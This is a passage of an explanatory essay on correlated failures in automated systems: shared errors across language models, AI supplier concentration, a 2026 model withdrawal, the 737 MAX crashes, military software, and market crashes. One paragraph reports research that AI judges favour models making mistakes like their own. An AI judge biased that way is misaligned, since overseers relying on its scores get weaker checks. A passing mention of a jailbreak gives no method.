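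Testing checkers in pairs doesn't show how often all of them will miss the same error. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, each of three checkers misses 100, and any two of them share 10 misses, as independence would predict. The number that all three miss could still be anything from 0 to 10. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, in general, data on pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. That rate also limits the group's accuracy, because no vote among the models' answers can be right when every model is wrong.

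### How often different models make the same mistakes

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out a theory of algorithmic monoculture, in which firms that all adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if that algorithm is the most accurate one available to each firm. Using models from different companies would avoid this if the models made different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they found the questions both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer.

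| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

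These figures matter most to someone who compares two models' answers and investigates when they differ. On Helm, that person would get no warning in 60 percent of the cases where both models were wrong. But random guessing is a low baseline, because some questions have one wrong answer that looks much better than the others, and people might choose it too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared each pair's agreement with how often other models chose the same wrong answers. It found that models whose outputs differed more also failed together less often.

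Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so careful human recruiters would also leave more than 0.3 percent without an interview. Still, applying to more firms helped applicants much less than it would have if the firms had ranked them independently.

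Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same mathematics problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent (95 percent interval 3.0 to 8.1). A statistical model fitted to the overlap in errors between each pair of models predicted 2.3 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models. Chen had already regraded the answers after finding that an earlier grading program misjudged wordy models.

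Multiple-choice tests can hide simultaneous failures, because in a large group some model will probably guess right. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7 percent of them.

### Whether a mixed group does better

A mixed group of models usually does better than copies of one model, but the gain is smaller than it would be if the models failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs and combined several versions of each program. On its measure of how much the extra versions helped, groups of five versions scored 0.44 if more than one model had written them and 0.27 if one model had written all five. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made less difference.

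*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of such research, describes an experiment in which a vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also reports that Nogueira and colleagues found that combining models brought less than half the gain expected if the models were independent. It warns against treating different company names as evidence of independence, because AI companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. The checkers also all work from the same specification, so if it is wrong, they may all approve a program that does the wrong thing.

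A majority vote among models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5 percent of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a user would not have known which one to believe. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right over 99 percent of the time. But in this study, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

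The overlap also weakens AI oversight, in which one model judges another's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own.

### A small number of suppliers

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three model providers accounted for 44 percent of all the model providers that firms reported, and the top three cloud providers for 73 percent of the cloud providers. Outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses, up from 17 percent in 2022.

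By 2026, third parties supplied 39 percent of the AI systems at UK financial firms and 53 percent of the systems most important to those firms, according to the next full survey, reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24 percent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77 percent for those they had built. These figures measure dependence on outside suppliers, not concentration, since a hundred firms could each buy from a different supplier. But 40 percent of respondents already rated dependence on critical suppliers a high or severe concern, and 63 percent expected to do so within three years.

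Dependence can also be hidden further down the supply chain. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications (*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, 2025). Chips are the most concentrated layer, and a few large companies supply both cloud computing and models.

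A bank that uses two models from different developers may run both on the same cloud. Suppose each model service is down for 44 hours a year. If the outages are independent, both are down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. If 9 of those 44 hours come from a cloud failure that affects both services, the bank has neither model for at least 9 hours.

Some evidence suggests that outages at one provider affect many users at once. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. Many investors must have been using ChatGPT for its outages to show up in market data, although the paper measured effects on trading, not accidents.

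A change to a model can be harder to notice than an outage because the service still answers, though it may make new mistakes for every customer at once. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a complaint from members of a working group in February 2026 that they had little control over suppliers' updates, which often came at short notice.

Financial authorities have become more worried about shared suppliers. In late 2025 the FSB still thought financial firms made little use of generative AI for critical functions. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports European Central Bank research which found that banks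 can face shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks. These warnings don't establish how likely such problems are. The FSB also concedes that dependence on outside suppliers is hard to monitor, because data are scarce and AI systems lack transparency.

Britain has started to supervise suppliers directly. Wraight lists the first four the Treasury designated as critical: Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the four is mainly a developer of AI models, so the new regime reaches such developers only through the cloud services they use.

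### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. The company thought the demonstrated jailbreak was minor because the software flaws it uncovered were already known and other public models could find them too.

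The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic restored the models gradually and added a new filter to block attempts to exploit them (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

The withdrawal had a single cause, a deliberate decision that everyone could understand at once, so it was not a normal accident. But it was a common-mode failure for any customer whose agents all ran on Fable 5, and a separate agent checking the others would have stopped along with them. A customer who had planned only for technical faults would also not have anticipated this cause. An American company lost access because of an order about foreigners, issued over a jailbreak the company had probably never heard of.

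The withdrawal also resembles a natural experiment, because all customers lost the models at the same time for a reason unrelated to how well they had prepared. But it was a mild test, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. A customer who used Fable 5 to summarize documents could have moved to an older Claude model that evening, while one whose agents needed the newer model's abilities had a harder choice. The withdrawal shows that many users can lose a leading model within hours, but it is weak evidence about how much harm that does. Measuring the harm would require comparing customers who had a tested substitute with those who did not.

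### Whether users can switch

The ability to switch models is a form of slack, and in some ways AI users have more of it than the operators of a nuclear power plant. Operators cannot quickly replace a reactor, but many companies already use software that sends each request to one of several models. The FSB adds that firms can store open-weight models, whose trained values anyone can download, and run them on their own machines. Suppliers cannot switch off these stored copies.

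This slack is limited because a substitute model may accept the same requests but behave differently. In Ma and colleagues' simulated companies, the model that was best at protecting restricted information was very poor at choosing who should review a contract. A company that switches models in an emergency may therefore end an outage but introduce errors it has not tested for.

It is also easier for one customer to switch models than for all of them to switch at once. If a popular model fails, its users will probably turn to the same few alternatives, which may not have enough computing capacity. The Bank of England's working group raised this concern in February. According to the Bank's June minutes, the workshop studying concentration had surveyed its members' professional contacts and concluded that there were few alternatives for models and computing power.

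Switching models quickly works well against outages but poorly against errors that several models share, because people switch only when they know something is wrong. They will notice an outage within minutes, but they may never notice a shared error, and a second model could repeat it.

### Whether one good model is safer than many

Using a variety of models also has disadvantages. The FSB notes that well-resourced suppliers can improve firms' resilience, and that using too many suppliers can make a firm's systems harder to manage. A shared model is also quicker to repair, because one correction can reach every customer. In the Colombian test, the best model gave fewer wrong answers than the vote.

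Whether sharing a model is worse than using different ones depends on whether simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread out. Suppose 100 hospitals can either share one model, which fails for all of them at once on 1 percent of days, or use 100 different models, each of which fails independently on 2 percent of days. An average of one hospital a day is without its model if they share, compared with two if they don't. If a failure only delays paperwork, the shared model is better.

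But a hospital that copes by sending patients to its neighbors relies on their spare capacity. The shared model's failures would remove that capacity at all 100 hospitals on three or four days a year. If the varied models failed independently, failures would hit more than ten hospitals on the same day less than once a century. Real models are not independent, so variety would protect the hospitals less than this. Each hospital choosing for itself would still have reason to pick the shared model, which fails half as often, so any decision to use varied models would probably have to come from someone responsible for all 100.

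## What investigations of automation disasters found: the 737 MAX and military systems

A part on which many others depend can cause a common-mode failure inside a single machine as well as across an industry. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a sensor on each plane sent false readings to several systems at once. The software followed fixed rules and was not trained on data, so these were not AI accidents. But a program acted repeatedly on false information, and investigators reconstructed the results almost second by second. They still disagreed about the causes, and it is hard to say whether Perrow's theory covers the crashes.

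### The flight software

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the airplane less stable in some situations. To compensate, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, seemed dangerously high. It ran only when the autopilot was off and the crew had retracted the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing. Pilots could reverse it with switches on the control wheel, a correction called trimming, but it could start again five seconds after they let go.

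The 737 MAX had an angle sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down while the two pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, traveling in a spare cockpit seat, recognized the problem. He told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they flew on safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

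The same airplane took off the next morning as flight 610. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the flight from the recorders. As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that normally means an airplane is flying too slowly to stay in the air. The captain's display showed a speed of 164 knots and the first officer's showed 173. Their altitude readings also differed, and the first officer asked the air traffic controller how high the airplane was.

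When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for about 10 seconds. They extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS, although nobody had told them it existed. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer needed more than a minute to find it. Meanwhile the flaps went up again, with no discussion on the voice recording, and MCAS resumed. Over the next five minutes or so, it pushed the nose down 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed it back up.

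The first officer was still working through the airspeed checklist, which did not cover the stabilizer. The captain sent for an engineer, then handed the controls to the first officer, who trimmed in shorter bursts, so the nose dropped further with almost every activation. The airplane hit the Java Sea about a minute later, and all 189 people on board died.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that one false angle reading could cause repeated nose-down commands. Pilots received written instructions for dealing with this but no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Ethiopian Airlines recorded that it had complied by revising its flight manual.

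Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Seconds after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one stayed near 15. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) traces the false value through the airplane:

| What received the false value or its results | Effect on the flight |
|---|---|
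| Stall warning | The captain's control column shook until near the end |
| Speed and altitude calculations | The captain's displays read lower than the first officer's |
| Minimum speed calculation | The autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed, then disconnected |
| Yaw damper, which steadies the tail | The airplane probably rolled from side to side because of this |
| Computer that sends commands to the automatic throttle | It stopped sending valid commands, without an explicit alert |
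| MCAS | The stabilizer pushed the nose down |

MCAS first acted 76 seconds after the sensor failed. About 35 seconds later, the first officer suggested cutting power to the stabilizer, as the new instructions required, and the captain agreed. The next MCAS command therefore had no effect, but the stabilizer was still tilted toward nose-down and the crew could no longer move it electrically. The engines stayed near takeoff power and the airplane exceeded its speed limit of 340 knots. The first officer tried to move the stabilizer by hand and reported that this was not working. For two and a half minutes, the crew pulled on the controls with an average force of 94 pounds.

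The crew then restored the power and trimmed the nose up in two short bursts. MCAS activated again within seconds, and the airplane went into a dive. The recordings stopped 23 seconds after that activation began. All 157 people on board died.

### What Boeing and the regulator knew

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal regulators assumed in their guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. On the accident flights, the Lion Air crew first trimmed against MCAS 11 seconds after it started, and the Ethiopian captain did so after 14 seconds, although he was already pulling hard on the control column.

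Boeing had also installed an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most MAX airplanes. Boeing discovered this before the first crash but did not tell the airlines until afterward. The company had rejected an MCAS warning light and removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manuals. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would make the airplane cheaper for airlines.

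The FAA knew less about MCAS than it should have when it certified the 737 MAX. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, found that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. By December 2018, however, the FAA had enough information to estimate that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The airplane kept flying while Boeing worked on a correction. After the second crash, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations.

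### One bad sensor or a system accident

Whether several failures interacted depends on what counts as a failure. On each flight, a malfunction in the left sensor alone started the sequence, and MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. The correction Boeing announced in response to the Indonesian report was also simple: MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would act only once on a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could pull. Both points suggest a component failure accident, because a designer can easily anticipate what a wrong reading will do when one sensor can trigger a powerful command.

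The House report rejected the idea of a single failure, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors. Not all of these factors interacted in Perrow's sense. For example, the captain of the flight from Denpasar did not mention the switches in the log, which deprived the next crew of useful information but did not change how the airplane behaved. The broken alert is a better example of a second failure, because it removed a clue that might have helped show how the other symptoms were connected.

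A better reason to call these crashes system accidents is that the crews could not make sense of the combination of symptoms they faced. On flight 302, one faulty sensor reading disturbed at least six functions, much like the shared heat exchanger in Perrow's example. The captain asked "What's going on?" less than 20 seconds after the sensor failed. Four minutes into the emergency, he and the first officer checked the warning lights and identified the left angle sensor, but it was listed under an anti-ice caution, which did not indicate that the sensor's readings were also causing the stabilizer to move.

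The interaction was therefore incomprehensible to the Lion Air crew, even though Boeing had tested something very similar in a simulator. The Ethiopian crew understood part of it, since they cut the power within 40 seconds. But they could not work out how to control the airplane afterward, when it was flying fast with the stabilizer in the wrong position. The FAA had warned every airline about the original fault before the second crash, so that crash is harder to call unforeseen than the first.

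There was also more slack than the speed of the final dives suggests. The Lion Air crew kept the airplane flying for five minutes, and the previous day's crew completed their trip once someone recognized the problem. As with the open relief valve at Three Mile Island, a crew that knew what to do had time to do it. Investigators disagree about how much time the Ethiopian crew had. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) says the Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing and called the dive "unrecoverable". The US National Transportation Safety Board had told the Ethiopian investigators that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered. NTSB (2022) explains that the board published its comments, an unusual step, because the Ethiopians had left them out. The summary in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian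 Airlines*, from the French investigation bureau BEA, lists sensor damage, inappropriate crew actions and MCAS together.

The fourth question, whether the organizations had made a serious effort at safety, is the easiest to answer. Boeing let one sensor control the system even though a simulator result had contradicted its assumption about pilots. The FAA later revoked the license of the Florida company that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, partly because the company had not kept proper repair records. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that Indonesian investigators found Lion Air should have grounded the airplane after its earlier faults, and that 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs.

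By Perrow's later definition, therefore, neither crash was a normal accident. I would call both component failure accidents by origin, but they show a weakness in his division between the two types. He associated operators' confusion with several interacting failures. Here, one foreseeable failure was enough to confuse trained crews because so many systems relied on the same reading. In the earlier example of six agents, a failure in their shared memory could confuse operators in the same way.

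### Failures that come from wrong beliefs

Some accidents fit neither of Perrow's categories because the engineers had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be false. The sociologist John Downer called these "epistemic accidents" in a 2011 article in the American Journal of Sociology. His main example is an older Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof over Hawaii in 1988. Engineers expected a crack in the airplane's skin to open a small flap that would release cabin pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks joined up and the whole section tore away.

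Downer argues that no amount of testing can remove this kind of error. Engineers cannot test everything, so they rely on theory to decide which tests resemble real use, and a mistake in the theory can carry over into the tests. Accidents from such errors do not require complexity or tight coupling, since a single simple part can fail this way. They should be more common in new kinds of design, where engineers have less experience to correct their beliefs. Engineers also learn from them, whereas a normal accident may be a coincidence that never happens again.

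The Hawaiian case is open to dispute, because US investigators blamed the airline's maintenance program for missing the damage. The MAX is a poor example of Downer's theory because a simulator test had already exposed the mistaken belief that pilots would respond within four seconds. His argument may apply better to AI models, which developers replace often and understand only partly. A developer can test a model thoroughly and still be wrong about whether the tests resemble the situations the model will face.

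### Software that its users did not help design

*Machine Failing*, a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in the Texas National Security Review, attributes many military accidents to a more ordinary cause, the way armed forces buy software. They have usually used the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor settles the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system. The people who will operate it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this produces confusing displays, hides some faults and leaves known ones uncorrected.

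On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Altitude readings from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. They had about four minutes between its appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The display had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, recalls shouting at his boss about the need for such an indicator.

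One reconstruction makes the Vincennes disaster look much more like a system accident. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, a number that a nearby American ship had entered, and then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Crew members who asked about 4474 would have received data on the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. Ding replies that the developers should have anticipated the danger of reassigning numbers without an alert. That is reasonable, but almost any interaction looks predictable once somebody has described it. The crew may instead have mistaken the airliner's decreasing distance for its altitude.

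The Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003 are similarly mixed evidence for Perrow's theory. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. A Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Before the F/A-18 was hit, radars close together had followed the same aircraft, and their pulses had produced false missile tracks. This fits the theory because each radar could work properly alone. The other two incidents involved no such interaction. The system had already had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft in exercises, and pilots were afraid to fly near it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

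The third accident Ding examines is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The ship's touch screens allowed different stations to control different propellers, and the crew lost track of which station controlled what. The designers had not consulted the Navy's own specialists in how people use equipment. Crews the Navy surveyed afterward overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. But the sailors on watch were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, so better software might not have prevented the collision.

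For contrast, the study describes the 2021 Kabul airlift, which the US Air Force planned with software built through repeated trials with users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, its developers fixed it within 12 hours with the users' help. Comparing this one success with three accidents under the waterfall method cannot show how much safer the newer method is, and a failure in planning flights is less dangerous than one in a weapon. Ding also allows that poor development may make a system complex and tightly coupled, so his explanation can add to Perrow's without replacing it.

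### The limits of accident investigations as evidence

Investigations provide much more detail than statistics, but they begin with disasters. Investigators closely studied the Lion Air flight from Denpasar because the same airplane crashed the next day. Otherwise, the flight might have left little more than a few lines in a maintenance log. The two crash reports don't show how many other crews handled a similar fault, or how many other companies ignored a troubling test without an accident.

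Suppose the makers of 100 aircraft designs each ignore a warning about a serious flaw, and two of the designs crash. Investigators will find an ignored warning in both cases. Ignoring a warning did not lead to a crash for the other 98 designs, but the warnings may still have been important. To estimate the danger, investigators would also have to study the designs that did not crash, and compare the flawed designs with ones that had no such flaw.

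Perrow's complaint about hindsight also applies to these reports. The investigators knew that the left sensor had failed, while the pilots had to find that fault among shaking controls, conflicting displays and spoken alarms. The complaint applies to Jaffe's memory of the argument over the Aegis display too, because he now knows how the display later misled a crew.

Investigators also work for institutions with their own interests. The Ethiopian government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and the bureau that investigated the crash answers to its transport ministry. The American board represented the country where Boeing built the airplane. Ding notes that military boards of inquiry usually consist of officers who avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. None of this proves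 that a finding is wrong, but it may explain why some causes receive more attention than others.

The purpose of an investigation also limits its use as a test of Perrow's theory. KNKT warns that its reports exist to improve safety and may mislead if used for anything else. An investigator looking for improvements will list every factor that someone could correct, whether or not those factors interacted.

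Evidence gathered before an accident avoids some of these problems. The US General Accounting Office published a review of Aegis testing three weeks after the Vincennes disaster, but it had finished the interviews for the review that March. It had already found that the tests were unrealistic, partly because crews could guess when and from where a simulated attack would come. The office had also examined five other weapons systems, so it had not chosen Aegis because of the disaster.

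## What investigations of automated markets found

Exchanges keep a timed record of every order, so after a market failure investigators can trace what the programs did almost trade by trade. The programs belong to rival firms that do not show each other their code, much like the opposing weapons that worried Scharre. In the two best-known failures, in 2010 and 2012, the programs acted independently and faster than people could follow, as large numbers of AI agents might. However, they mostly used fixed rules and were not AI in today's sense.

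### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors had been nervous all day about bad economic news from Europe. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said that sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Each minute, the program aimed to sell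 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

This rule created a feedback loop. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold a contract for a very short time before reselling it. They soon began selling too, often to one another. Every resale added to the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The fund company finished selling in about 20 minutes, though it had once taken over five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

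Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the E-mini lost more than 5 percent. Buy orders waiting on the exchange had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling because they traded on other exchanges that had not stopped. Firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had set their systems to pause after unusual price movements so that staff could check for errors. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they left the market without buyers. Exchanges then matched some sell orders with one-cent bids that firms had entered only as a formality. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from those of moments before.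 By 3:00 most shares were again trading near their earlier prices.

The official account of the 2010 flash crash may be incomplete. The 2010 findings did not mention Navinder Sarao, a British trader. In 2015 US authorities charged him with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, in order to push the price down, on the day of the crash and on other days. He later pleaded guilty. Researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

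### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to exchanges, traded by mistake for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which split a large order into small ones, but left its code on the router. A counter told Power Peg to stop once it had traded enough shares.
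2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. Nothing would now stop it if it ever started.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. To switch the new code on, it reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, which it intended to delete.
4. In the last days of July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked.
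5. On 1 August the seven servers worked correctly. Orders that reached the eighth started Power Peg, which sent out new orders without end.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

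After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not block orders. Technicians searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million per minute of faulty trading.

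### The four questions

| | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Did several failures interact? | Programs interacted, but hardly anything had failed | Yes: the untested counter, the reused setting and the missed server |
| Was it unforeseen, and incomprehensible at the time? | Yes | Staff did not understand it in time, but a simple check would have found the cause |
| Was there too little slack? | Yes, until the pause | Partly. Knight could have disconnected the router at any point |
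| Had the organization made a serious effort at safety? | Mixed, and no one organization ran the whole market | No |

The flash crash fits Perrow's idea of a system accident better than it fits his definition. High-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, and the fund's program did what its users had asked. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the loss came from working parts that affected one another in a way nobody had planned. Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit". No firm could see the whole sequence as it happened, and regulators needed almost five months to describe it even with complete records.

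Perrow's fourth question assumes that some organization is responsible for the system. The fund company took an avoidable risk by using a program that ignored price. The CME had installed a safeguard that worked. The firms whose systems paused were also trying to be careful, but their caution made the fall in share prices worse.

Knight had several interacting failures and a confused staff, so it meets the criteria in the first two questions better than one might expect. But the failures were ordinary, and the SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a second person to check the servers could have prevented the accident. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It corrected that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would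 pay $12 million, in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them, but it is hard to dispute that the controls were missing.

### Perrow on the financial crisis of 2008

Perrow himself applied his fourth question to finance. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) argued that the American financial sector had become highly complex and tightly coupled, and that an unusual number of mortgage defaults therefore grew into a system accident. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), a chapter in the same volume, Perrow rejected this use of his theory. He agreed that the sector was complex and tightly coupled, but blamed executives who knew they were exposing their firms, clients and society to great risks. In his view, complexity and coupling only made deception easier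 and spread the damage further. In a talk that April, *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks* (2010), he complained that social scientists had neglected the role of individuals.

Perrow pointed to a decade of deregulation and plentiful warnings, though he called his evidence anecdotal. An executive might also have expected many borrowers to default without foreseeing how the losses would spread or which distant banks would then fail. On Perrow's four-part standard, that executive fails the question about effort, but the interaction could still count as unforeseen.

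His argument is awkward to apply to AI, because the heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that their technology could do enormous harm. If awareness of the risk is enough to rule out a normal accident, hardly any serious accident at those companies could be one, even if nobody had imagined how it would happen.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. It deliberately adds slack, giving people time to find out what is happening and buyers time to return. According to the law firm Sidley (2020), the US market-wide breaker, which exchanges first adopted in 1988, had stopped trading only once before 2020, in 1997. It did not stop trading during the flash crash. Exchanges revised it in 2012, and a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 now halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes in the last 35 minutes of the day. A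 fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes a second safeguard, also from 2012, that covers individual shares. Computers average a share's price over the previous five minutes and set a band around that average, usually 5 percent either way for large companies. A share with an average price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower edge, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw it. Otherwise trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

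Prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times in 2025. Nearly nine in ten of these cases resolved within 15 seconds, and the other 10,763 led to a pause. Pauses are routine, at about 43 a day, and they should prevent one-cent trades like those of 2010. But the bands apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m., and the committee is still working on rules for overnight trading.

The market-wide circuit breaker had its main test in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered the 7 percent halt four times in eight trading days.

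| Date | Time of halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The exchanges' own study, the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and prices fluctuated less after trading resumed. DerivSource reports similar findings from the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body. Both groups represent exchanges, which designed and run the breakers. The calming is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a halt begins when prices are moving unusually fast. They would often have slowed down anyway, and nobody can observe the same morning without the halt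 to compare.

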